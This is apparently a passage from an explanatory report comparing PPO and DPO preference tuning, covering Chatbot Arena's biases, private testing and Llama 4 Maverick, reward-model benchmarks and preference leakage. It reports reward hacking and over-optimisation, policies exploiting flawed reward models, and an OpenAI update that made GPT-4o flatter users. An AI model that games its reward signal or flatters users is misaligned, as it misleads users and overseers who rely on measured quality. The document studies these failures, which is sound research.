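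Ivison and colleagues suggest that Arena's volunteers "generally prefer more toxic completions". The scores are equally consistent with voters disliking refusals. When one model declines a request and the other complies, a visitor who wanted the answer will usually vote for the second, and DPO then trains the model to comply. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* gives this explanation some support. It examines votes between GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and finds that Claude refused slightly too many requests. Ivison and colleagues also removed ties from the data, so a visitor who found neither answer to a harmful request acceptable would have had little influence on the training.

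Something specific to the Arena votes caused the drop. DPO on each of the twelve other datasets, several of which were also labelled by people, left the safety score between 89.5 and 93.1. The method also mattered, since PPO on the 2023 votes lowered safety about half as much as DPO did.

The experiment doesn't show that the top models on Arena are unsafe. A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests by other means and still win most votes, because few votes involve such requests. In the data of Chiang and colleagues, an automatic filter flagged 3% of requests as unsafe. If all those votes counted and a model lost every one to an otherwise equal rival, its win rate would fall from 50% to 48.5%, lowering its score by about 10 points. The ranking therefore barely reflects safety and slightly favours less cautious models. A developer who optimises directly for votes may make a model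 much less cautious.

### Private testing

In 2025 the debate about Arena shifted from its voters to the companies whose models it ranks. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on two million Arena comparisons and 243 models. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose own models compete on the site. They found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of a model under code names and could then publish only the one they preferred. By asking the anonymous models who had made them, the researchers attributed 27 private versions to Meta and 10 to Google between January and March 2025. They found none from academic laboratories.

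Testing many versions raises the best score for two reasons. Each measured score includes some luck, and the highest of several scores is likely to be a lucky one. The versions may also really differ, in which case testing finds the one that voters like most. Singh and colleagues combine the two effects in a formula for the expected gain from publishing the best of N versions:

gain ≈ √(σ_true² + σ_noise²) × √(2 ln N)

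Here σ_true is the spread of the versions' real scores and σ_noise is the measurement error, about 6 points after 3,000 votes.

The size of the gain became the main point of dispute. The site's operators, then called LMArena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. The figures below come from both sides.

| Estimate | Versions tested | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, summary of findings | 10 | about 100 |
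| Singh and colleagues, main text and appendix | 20 | about 50 |
| Singh and colleagues, identical versions | 50 | 18 |
| LMArena | 50 | about 11 |

The first two rows contradict each other, since ten versions can't yield more than twenty versions do in the same simulation. Singh and colleagues explain only the figure of 50 in detail, so the widely repeated 100 looks like an error or a leftover from an earlier draft.

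Both simulated figures depend on how much the versions are assumed to differ. The best of twenty draws from a normal distribution averages 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so a gain of 50 points requires a spread of about 27 points. A gain of 100 from ten versions would require a spread of about 65. LMArena's objection that the researchers chose this spread arbitrarily is fair, because only the companies know how much their private versions differ. The two sides nearly agree on how much luck alone adds. The formula slightly overstates the gain from picking the best of 50 identical versions, and the exact average is 14 points, close to LMArena's 11.

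Singh and colleagues also tried it on the live site by submitting the same 8-billion-parameter model twice. It scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models in between. LMArena correctly replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise, but a company allowed to keep only the higher score would benefit from that noise. Two different versions of a 32-billion-parameter model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between, though these intervals also overlap.

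LMArena's broader answer is that any provider may test as many versions as the site has room for, that it has published this policy since March 2024, and that luck affects a score less as new votes come in after release. It promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. It also defended the testing itself, saying in a statement quoted by The Decoder that if testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences, "that's a positive thing".

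The software developer Simon Willison thought an earlier reply missed the point. In his view, a company that can quietly drop its weaker scores has an incentive to game the ranking, and the public loses information about how well the company builds models. Fresh votes remove the luck from the winner's score, but they do not show how many versions lost. That number matters when comparing tuning methods, because a company that picks the best of 27 versions can outrank one that submits a single model, even if both tune their models in the same way and equally well.

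### Learning the test

Companies also receive data when their models appear on the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19% of this data, OpenAI 20%, and 83 open-weight models together 30%. The data can be useful because some prompts recur. Of the prompts that reached Cohere's models in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January.

Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times, each time with a different share of Arena data in the training mix, to see how much the data could help.

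| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard prompts | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but general knowledge did not improve. LMArena points out that GPT-4o, not people, judged these answers, so the experiment can't show how a model's Arena score would change. It still shows that a team with access to Arena's prompts can raise its score on Arena-Hard, an automatic benchmark, without making the model more knowledgeable.

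### Llama 4 Maverick

Companies can tune a model for the vote, as Meta did for its April 2025 release of Llama 4. One of the Llama 4 models, Maverick, entered the Arena leaderboard in second place. According to the news report *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, users were confused because the Maverick they could use did not seem better than models ranked below it. Meta had entered a slightly different version that was "optimized for conversationality".

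The operators said afterwards that they had helped Meta test Llama 4 before its release, as they had helped many other developers. In a statement quoted by Willison, they also said that they publish a score only for the model a company releases publicly. But Maverick's second place belonged to a version the public could not download.

The votes may have been sincere. People who compared the conversational version with its rivals often preferred it, and the ranking recorded that. It was a mistake to read the score as a measure of the released model. The case shows that one developer could produce two versions of a model that differed noticeably in how much voters liked them, and that it chose to release the less popular one.

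### Separating style from content

If voters like long, well-formatted answers, a model can climb the ranking without giving better information. In August 2024 the leaderboard's operators, then called LMSYS, tried to measure this effect in *Does style matter?* They began by asking why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and why Claude ranked lower than many users thought it should.

Their method, style control, works like the length correction that Dubois and colleagues built for AlpacaEval. It adds terms for length and Markdown formatting to the Bradley–Terry formula, then uses regression on all the votes to estimate the models' strengths and the effects of style together. If longer answers alone raise a model's share of the votes against an equal rival from 50% to 57%, the ordinary ranking puts it about 50 points ahead, and style control removes that lead.

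The ranking changed when LMSYS controlled for length and formatting. This is consistent with Interconnects' comparison, which describes GPT-4o-mini's answers as full of lists and line breaks. *VisionArena* (2024), which covers conversations about images, likewise attributes the ranking of the highest-rated open model, InternVL2, largely to its response style.

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and Li (2025) extended the adjustment to emoji and to how positive or negative an answer sounds, because newer models on the site had become more emotionally expressive. They warn that the analysis is observational and that better answers may also happen to sound more positive. The adjustment also doesn't address refusals, which are a matter of content.

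Style control matters especially for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Instruct, the REINFORCE model from NVIDIA's second trial, because its very high Arena-Hard score came with longer answers. An LLM judge and human voters may both have been responding to length and formatting, so a high score from the judge is weak evidence of a high rank among voters once those are controlled for.

### One score for people who disagree

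Even if voters were careful and weren't swayed by style, they would still want different things, which is a problem because the Bradley–Terry formula gives each model a single score. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask whether training methods built on that formula even satisfy people on average. They assume that each user assigns a personal value, or utility, to every answer and makes choices that follow their own Bradley–Terry formula. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could achieve to the average utility of the policy the method produces. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that users may get only half the average utility that was possible.

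In a small example of how this can happen, two answers, A and B, have utilities between 0 and 1, and a user prefers A with probability σ(10 × (utility of A − utility of B)).

| Users | Utility of A | Utility of B | Chance of preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of users | 0.3 | 0 | 95% |
| 40% of users | 0 | 1 | almost 0% |
| Average | 0.18 | 0.40 | 57% |

A wins 57% of the votes. If A and B were models on Arena, A would lead by 50 points. A reward model trained on these votes would also score A higher, and without a KL penalty, the policy that maximizes that score would always give A. Yet users would be more than twice as well off on average with B. This is because the majority likes A only a little while the minority likes B a lot, and votes record hardly anything about how much people care.

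The number 10 in the example is the temperature, which sets how reliably users choose the answer they value more. Call it t. (Gölz and colleagues write it as β, but it has nothing to do with the β of the KL penalty.) They prove the following for large t:

| Method | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|
| Nash learning from human feedback | About t/2, the best any method can guarantee |
| RLHF or DPO, no KL limit | At least about t |
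| RLHF or DPO, with a KL limit | Exponential in t or unbounded, depending on how pairs are sampled |

Nash learning looks for a policy whose answers would win at least half the votes against those of any other policy, instead of giving each answer a score. It would still choose A in the example above, so it doesn't solve the problem that votes don't record how strongly people prefer an answer. It does have a better guarantee across all cases, including those with many possible answers.

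These are worst-case results, so they do not show how much satisfaction is lost with real users. They also do not favor either family, because the same lower bounds apply to RLHF with PPO and to DPO. If both methods optimize for the wrong average, a benchmark that fits the same kind of model to the same kind of vote will not show the error.

Leaderboard rankings, like the theorem's result about training, can depend on how pairs are sampled. Singh and colleagues simulated four models whose strengths varied between two kinds of task, with prompts shifting from one kind to the other. When they retired one model halfway through, the final ranking differed from the one they got when all four stayed. On the real site, 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in comparisons by spring 2025, while the mix of languages and topics kept changing. An old model's score may therefore reflect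 questions that visitors no longer ask.

### The leaderboard in 2026

Arena has grown from a university project into a business. Constantin (2026) reports in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June. The site now also ranks models for other work, such as web development and video, with a separate ranking for each.

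Scores at the top of the main ranking are very close. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Claude Fable 5 led in the first week of September with 1,507 points (±5) after 27,189 votes. Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,505, and all of the top ten had at least 1,492. With a 15-point lead, the first model would win about 52% of votes against the tenth. IT之家 notes that scores within the margin of error count as ties, and that the scores reflect users' subjective preferences, not an absolute test of ability.

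With gaps this small, even small effects can decide the order. The 11 points that LMArena itself attributed to luck in private testing would cover most of the gap between tenth place and first, at least until new votes arrived. So would the 10 points that a cautious model might lose by refusing unsafe requests. Arena can still separate a strong model from a weak one, using real people and new questions. Among the leading models, its order gives little information about which is more honest or safer, and none about which tuning method the developers should have used.

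## Does a better proxy score mean a better tuned model?

Benchmarks and votes test a finished model. During training, researchers need a quicker measure, so they use a proxy, which is an internal score that stands in for quality. For reward-based methods, the usual proxy is how accurately the reward model picks the better of two answers. For reward-free methods, it is how often the policy gives the better answer a higher probability. Either score can improve a lot without the tuned model getting better.

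### Testing the reward model alone

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first general test of reward models. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer. The reward model scores the two answers separately and gets the item right if the chosen one scores higher, so guessing would get 50%. The prompts cover ordinary chat, trick questions, reasoning and safety. In the coding items, the rejected answer contains a bug. In most safety items, the chosen answer refuses a harmful request, but in 250 it answers a harmless question that only sounds dangerous.

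DPO models can be tested the same way, because their log-ratios act as rewards. The 70-billion-parameter DPO version of Tülu 2 scored 97.5% on ordinary chat, about as well as the best dedicated reward models. On older collections of human preferences it scored 52.8%, while the leading dedicated models scored 71% to 75%. *RM-Bench* (2024) found the opposite pattern. When style favored the worse answer, one leading dedicated reward model scored 46.6%, worse than guessing, and DPO models did better overall. Neither type of model clearly learns the more accurate reward.

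*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the original test harder by offering four answers with only one correct, which lowers the score for guessing to 25%. Most of the prompts are new and come from real users. The benchmark also adds tests of factual accuracy, following precise instructions, and questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. For these questions, a reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one without strongly favouring any of the right ones. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original.

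### What a better reward model does for the policy

Ivison and colleagues trained four reward models and used each one to tune the same 13-billion-parameter model with PPO. They trained two on UltraFeedback alone and two on a larger mixture of datasets. They also tested each reward model without policy training by having it pick the best of 16 answers from the SFT model (best-of-16).

| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from best-of-16 | School mathematics after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Average after PPO |
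|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | +5.8 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13 billion, mixture | 79.8 | +7.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70 billion, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | +10.3 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70 billion, mixture | 73.9 | +9.5 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

The mixture raised the smaller reward model's RewardBench score from 61.0 to 79.8, but the policy's average fell from 62.2 to 61.6. That drop could be noise, but the policy did not improve despite the reward model's gain of almost 19 points in accuracy. The best policy came from the larger UltraFeedback reward model, and most of its gain was in mathematics. All four PPO policies, including the one trained with the lowest-scoring reward model, beat the 61.0 average that DPO reached with UltraFeedback.

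Malik and colleagues found much the same with more reward models. Across 113 of them, the RewardBench 2 score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance when the reward model picked the best of 16 answers. The score was a weaker guide when they used PPO to tune an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 with 17 reward models. The weakest reward models produced worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 produced policies of similar quality, close to that of a DPO model trained on the same preferences.

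Some of the highest-scoring reward models barely helped the policy. These reward models started from a different fine-tuned version of Llama than the policy did. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model rather than use the model itself. A decent accuracy score seems to be necessary for PPO, but above that level it is little help in choosing a reward model.

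Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Helping or Herding?* For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds. On summarisation and helpfulness, the models' accuracy on held-out pairs had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. Yet two models with different pretraining seeds gave the top score to different answers, out of 16, more than half the time. Training a policy against one of them increased the disagreement, because the policy moved towards answers unlike those in the preference data. Two reward models can therefore do equally well on a fixed test and still produce policies that behave differently.

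### Which measures predict human votes?

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested reward models using human votes on the policies trained with them. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine reward models scored the answers. For each reward model, they paired the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, as chosen, with one from a randomly selected rank, as rejected, and trained a copy of Llama on the pairs with DPO. The nine copies therefore differed only in which reward model had labelled their data.

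Visitors to Chatbot Arena compared the copies blind in September 2024, casting 12,190 votes. The copies scored from 1,172 to 1,216, and the untuned model scored 1,178. Four copies clearly beat it, and the other five had confidence intervals that overlapped with its own. The copy tuned with the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model scored 31 points higher than the copy tuned with the 20-billion-parameter version.

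The researchers then checked which tests of the reward models would have predicted these results.

| Measure of the reward model | Correlation with the policy's Arena result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on 16,038 earlier human votes | 0.77 |
| The same, judged by its weaker categories of prompt | up to 0.80 |
| Agreement with the human ranking of 20 models | near 0 |
| RewardBench score | negative |

The near-zero result matters because the usual defence of LLM judges is that they rank models in the same order as people do. A reward model could do that and still compare individual pairs of answers poorly, and training uses those comparisons. The weaker categories may predict well because a policy can exploit any kind of prompt on which its reward model is unreliable.

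With nine policies, the 95% interval around 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The best of many measures will also look good partly by luck. Frick and colleagues picked reward models that already did well on RewardBench, which left a narrow range of scores for measuring a correlation. They used offline DPO, and they caution that PPO may need different qualities in a reward model. The best predictor and the outcome both came from votes on the same website, so the study shows how to predict what those voters like. The study did not measure honesty or safety.

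### Ranking accuracy in tuned policies

A DPO model has no separate reward model to test, but it assigns a probability to every answer. Its ranking accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the probability of the chosen answer, π(y_c|x), is at least as large as that of the rejected answer, π(y_r|x). RewardBench instead scores DPO models by comparing how far each answer's probability has moved from the reference model's.

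In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024), Chen, Malladi and colleagues found that most preference-tuned models they tested had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common datasets. On one set of pairs that several people had labelled, four well-known 7-billion-parameter models scored 40% to 42%, or 53% to 54% when adjusted for length.

To see how much of this was unavoidable, they worked out what perfect training would achieve. If a share α of raters prefers the chosen answer, the best policy under either PPO's or DPO's objective satisfies

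π(y_c|x) / π(y_r|x) = [π_ref(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)] × (α / (1 − α))^(1/β)

With β at 0.1 and 60% of raters favouring the chosen answer, the last factor is 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58. Perfect training would therefore correct the order unless the reference model made the rejected answer more than about 58 times as likely as the chosen one. For three of the four models, typical settings of β gave an ideal accuracy of 97% or more, far above their actual accuracy.

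The DPO loss explains much of the gap. Let c be the logarithm of how many times likelier the rejected answer is under the reference model. Rearranging the loss for one pair gives

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y_c|x) / π(y_r|x)) + c])

The policy ranks the pair correctly only when the logarithm inside the brackets is at least zero, so the loss must be at most −log σ(βc). Every pair's loss starts at 0.693, whether or not the reference model ranks the pair correctly, because DPO measures change from the reference model. The table assumes that β is 0.1 and both answers have 200 tokens. A pair's weight is how strongly it influences the policy's updates, and it starts at 0.5.

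| c | Average gap per token | Loss needed to correct the order | Pair's weight by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.313 | 0.27 |
| 30 | 0.15 | 0.049 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.007 | 0.01 |

A modest gap per token adds up over a long answer, so the pair loses most of its influence on training before its order changes. When Chen and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF, the loss fell steadily. But when the held-out loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference model had ranked wrongly. Most of the improvement in loss came from widening the gap in pairs already in the right order.

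A model that gives the worse of two stored answers a higher probability has not necessarily failed. Each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below 1, so a good long answer is often less likely than a poor short one. Users also see only what the model writes, not the stored answers. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. It also doesn't separate reward-based from reward-free tuning, since Llama 2 Chat, which Meta trained with PPO, scored about the same as the DPO models.

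The relationship between ranking accuracy and win rate changes during training. In the same researchers' experiments, both rose while the policy was close to the reference model. As the policy moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the loss on held-out pairs was still improving. Tang and colleagues similarly found that policies can get better at classifying stored answers without getting better at writing new ones.

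### Over-optimisation

A proxy score that keeps rising while real quality falls is a sign of over-optimisation, also called reward hacking. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested whether a better proxy score means a better model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a study done at OpenAI. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller proxy reward models on 100,000 pairs labelled by the gold model. They then optimised against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n (choosing the answer with the highest proxy score out of n), and tracked the gold score.

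The proxy score kept climbing while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, two formulas fitted the gold score R well:

best-of-n: R = d × (a − b × d)

PPO: R = d × (a − b × log d)

Here a describes the early gain and b describes how quickly over-optimisation sets in. If a is 1 and b is 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, equivalent to picking the best of about 148 answers, and returns to zero at d = 4. PPO's curve peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 2.7 times that value, so it declines more gradually.

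Larger proxy reward models and more preference data both raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty, the usual safeguard, did not improve the gold score at a given distance from the starting model. It had the same effect as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

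DPO-type methods show a similar curve. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and a related method, SLiC, each with seven values of β, and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with human-written ones. As the policies moved further from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. With a weak KL constraint, most runs performed best after training on only a quarter of the data.

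PPO's formula also fitted these win rates, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. The smallest model over-optimised almost at once, while the largest model trained with IPO hardly did so at all. Correcting for answer length did not remove the problem, so the policies were exploiting more than length. The DPO loss and the accuracy of the implied rewards had little or no correlation with win rate, so neither was useful for detecting over-optimisation.

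GPT-4's preferences are also a proxy, and scores on another benchmark can peak at a different point. When Ivison and colleagues extended PPO training, AlpacaEval scores kept improving while scores on school mathematics and IFEval fell, so a researcher who looked only at AlpacaEval would have kept training.

### Newer evidence

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports over-optimisation in online DPO. The researchers tuned small models from the Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma families to be harmless, labelling the answers with scorers of different strengths. They then measured each policy's win rate against its SFT model, using the scorer from that run, and tested the policy's general abilities on seven standard benchmarks.

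With DeBERTa, a deliberately weak scorer, win rates often passed 90% while benchmark accuracy fell by more than 10 points. Stronger scorers produced smaller changes in both. With a strong reward model from the Skywork series, Qwen3's win rate stayed at around 50% to 60%. Gemma's average loss with DeBERTa was 12 points, but the standard deviation was 14 because some runs collapsed and others did not. Oh and colleagues show that a model can have a high win rate despite damage to its other abilities. The seven benchmarks do not measure harmlessness, so the results do not show whether the models became more harmful.

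More preference data delays the peak, but the effect grows slowly. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If that law held exactly, going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise the best achievable gain by only about 40%. Aouad et al. tested best-of-n and a simulation of ideal KL-penalised training, but did not train any policies.

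### Does doing without a reward model help?

PPO uses a reward model to score new answers throughout training, so it can find and repeat whatever the reward model scores too highly. Offline DPO avoids this problem because it doesn't score new answers. But it can still drift towards answers that nobody has compared, as Xu and colleagues showed. Rafailov and colleagues found the same with IPO and SLiC in a small simulation.

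Theory also gives no reason to expect reward-free methods to be exempt. Aouad and colleagues prove a limit on how much any method can gain from a given number of comparisons, with or without a reward model. However, the proof assumes that the quality of one answer reveals nothing about the quality of another, which is too pessimistic for language. Online DPO lacks even the partial protection of offline DPO because it relies on a scorer, as PPO does.

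The evidence does not show which family over-optimises more. The PPO and DPO curves come from different models, tasks and judges, and Gao and colleagues found that KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods, since PPO used far more of it than best-of-n for the same improvement. Having a reward model does make some defences possible. Eisenstein and colleagues combined the scores of five reward models, which reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it, because the five shared some errors. Policies tuned for helpfulness, for example, still overused formulaic answer formats. In 2025 such a failure reached the public, and OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o flatter its users.

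With both reward-based and reward-free tuning, a developer has to test newly written answers during training, using a judge that does not share the weaknesses of the training signal.

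## Which choices in an evaluation put one family ahead?

Anyone comparing a reward-based method with a reward-free one must decide how carefully to tune each, what to hold equal, who labels the data, who grades the answers and which version of each model to report. Many of these choices change scores by more than the 0.7 points that separated PPO from DPO in Ivison and colleagues' trial, and some reverse the ranking.

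### How carefully each method is tuned

PPO has more settings than DPO, so it is easier to run badly. Xu and colleagues measured how much this matters by starting with a plain version of PPO, which used 64 answers per update, and adding three changes one after another:

- Advantage normalisation rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard size, so that a reward of 10 for working code does not cause an oversized update.
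- Larger batches, of 512 answers, make each update less noisy.
- A moving reference model slowly follows the policy, so that the KL penalty does not tie the policy to the SFT model for the whole of training.

The table gives a held-out reward for conversation (HH-RLHF, 7 billion parameters) and the percentage of APPS programming problems solved within five attempts (34 billion parameters).

| Version | Conversation | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition |
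|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6 | 10.1 | 3.9 |
| Plain PPO | 0.706 | 18.0 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| + advantage normalisation | 0.716 | 38.1 | 11.4 | 4.6 |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3 | 14.6 | 7.5 |
| + moving reference model | 0.718 | 44.4 | 18.0 | 9.1 |

Iterated DPO solved 34.2% of the introductory problems with the same base model, 16 points more than plain PPO but 10 fewer than fully tuned PPO. Advantage normalisation alone put PPO ahead of iterated DPO, although PPO did not overtake SFT on these problems until the batches were larger. Tuning PPO hardly mattered in conversation, where even plain PPO scored well above DPO's 0.611.

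Programming may be more sensitive to batch size because success is rarer. If 2% of a model's programs pass their tests, a batch of 64 has about a 27% chance of containing no working program, and PPO learns little from such a batch. A batch of 512 would contain about ten working programs.

Xu and colleagues tuned DPO less thoroughly. They tried several batch sizes and, in a separate test, three values of β, which made little difference, but they report only one learning rate (the size of each training step). In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) found that the best learning rate differs between reward-free methods and strongly affects benchmark scores. They tried four rates for every method, and Xu and colleagues used the highest of these. A wider search might therefore have improved DPO's results somewhat, but nothing suggests that it would have closed the gap on programming.

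In the 2023 experiments that introduced DPO, the PPO baseline for conversation was weak. It was a model someone else had trained, and no prompt or sampling setting the researchers tried made it beat the untuned 2.8-billion-parameter model from which DPO training had started. As a rough stand-in for PPO, they used a reward model to pick the best of 128 answers, and DPO did about as well. When Xu and colleagues tuned PPO carefully a year later, it beat DPO on the same dataset.

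The starting model can also put a method at a disadvantage. On APPS, Xu and colleagues trained the 13-billion-parameter Code Llama both from the pretrained model and from a version that had gone through SFT on programming problems.

| Starting model | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.24% | 13.8% | 13.6 points |
| After SFT | 12.8% | 15.1% | 2.3 points |

DPO did not work without SFT, while PPO performed nearly as well without it as with it. An evaluation that skips SFT would therefore make PPO look far better than DPO, but a developer who always runs SFT first would see only the smaller gap that remains after SFT.

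### What the comparison holds equal

DPO's inventors compared methods by the reward each achieved at a given KL divergence from the reference model. They trained GPT-2 Large, a small model, to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier both labelled the preference pairs and scored the results. The comparison covered 22 training runs of several methods, with different settings to control how far the model could move from the reference. DPO achieved the highest reward at every KL divergence, beating even a version of PPO that trained directly on the classifier's scores.

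This measure penalizes distance from the reference model. That makes sense if the reference model has abilities worth protecting, but users see only the answers. A method that gains less reward per unit of KL can still produce better answers if it can move further before quality drops. Meng and colleagues found that when training started from a weak version of Mistral, a lower β could improve AlpacaEval 2 scores despite the higher KL divergence. They suggest that staying close to a weak model has little benefit.

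Comparing methods at equal KL doesn't always favour DPO. Tang and colleagues also compared them this way and generally found that online training did better than offline training. The film-review task also favoured DPO, because the classifier defined what counted as a good answer, so its labels contained no errors.

Sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, also affected the result. At temperature zero, the best setting for both methods, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones in 61% of comparisons and PPO's did in 57%. At high temperatures, PPO could fall to the level of the untuned model while DPO was much less affected, so a test there would have made DPO's lead look much larger.

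Holding compute equal would also help DPO. In NVIDIA's second trial, PPO and REINFORCE also needed a reward model, which Wang and colleagues trained in two stages of about 24 and 8 node-hours. Including that training, PPO took 82 node-hours and REINFORCE 96, about five and six times DPO's 16. Searching for good settings widens the gap. If each one took a full run, trying 75 settings for PPO would take 3,750 node-hours, and trying six for DPO would take 96.

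Wang and colleagues found that two passes through the data worked better than three, so a developer using DPO could not simply put the resources it saves into more training on the same pairs. The developer would have to use them for something else, such as more preference data or a larger model. None of the trials described here tested DPO with the full resources used for PPO.

Most matched trials instead hold the preference labels equal, which favours reward-based methods because they can also learn from fresh answers. This is sensible when human labels are scarce, but when computing time is scarce, it hides most of the extra computation needed for the better performance.

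### Who labels the answers and who grades them

A reward-based method will almost always score well if the reward model used to train the policy also grades it, because training optimizes the policy for that score. Online DPO benefits in the same way when the reward model labels its pairs. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem in their conversational trial by grading with a separate reward model. They also had four people compare each pair of answers. People preferred PPO to DPO by 45 to 29, with 26 ties, which is close to the 42 to 30 result when GPT-4 judged. PPO's lead over iterated DPO was smaller, at 38 to 33 with 29 ties.

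A less obvious problem arises when the language model that judges a test is related to the one that produced the training data. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested whether a judge favours "student" models that learned from it or from a related model. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, on each set of answers. The judges then compared the students on prompts from Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.

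For two students and their two related judges, let w_own be the win rate a student gets from its own related judge, and w_avg the average of its win rates from both judges. The leakage score is the average, over the two students, of

(w_own − w_avg) / w_avg

If each judge gives its own student 60% of the wins and the other judge gives that student 40%, the score is (60 − 50)/50, or 20%. A score of zero means the choice of judge makes no difference on average.

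With the Mistral students, leakage averaged 23.6% between GPT-4o and Gemini and 16.4% between Llama and Gemini, but almost zero between GPT-4o and Llama. The larger Qwen students showed the same pattern. Li and colleagues then used the Mistral students of GPT-4o and Gemini to test weaker connections between the judge and the training data.

| How the student is connected to the judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 | Average |
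|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the judge's own answers | 28.7% | 18.4% | 23.6% |
| SFT on answers from a model that learned from the judge, with new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% | 22.3% |
| SFT on answers from another model in the judge's series | 10.1% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| SFT on answers from a different series by the same company | 3.3% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| DPO on pairs that the judge labelled | 7.7% | 2.7% | 5.2% |

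The DPO result is the most relevant to preference tuning. Li and colleagues attribute its lower leakage to the training method, but the judge wrote the answers for SFT and only chose between two existing answers for DPO. DPO might leak more if the judge had written those answers. The experiment also included no reward-based method, so it cannot show which family picks up more of the judge's preferences.

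Even a 7.7% bias is enough to affect a close ranking. If two models were equally good and the bias were symmetrical, each judge would prefer its own student in about 54% of comparisons, so switching judges would change a model's win rate by nearly eight percentage points. In the trials covered so far, the judge is often related to the model that rated the training data. GPT-4 supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback, a frequent source of preference pairs, and a version of GPT-4 is the usual judge for AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard.

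Much of the leakage came from style. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove style but keep the content, leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing formatting reduced it to 9.8%. The judges could not tell which answers came from their own students, so they were probably responding to familiar features without recognising the source. Asking the judge to avoid the bias did not help, but a statistical correction based on held-out examples cut a related measure of bias from 17.8 to 7.3.

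Reward models seem to have the same problem. Wang and colleagues compared their best reward model, which was trained on human annotations, with a Skywork model whose training data included GPT-4's judgements. On RewardBench's hard chat section, Skywork led by one or two points where people had decided the right answer, and by 11 to 19 points where GPT-4 had. The two models differed in other ways, but a general difference in quality would not explain why the gap depended so strongly on who had decided the answers.

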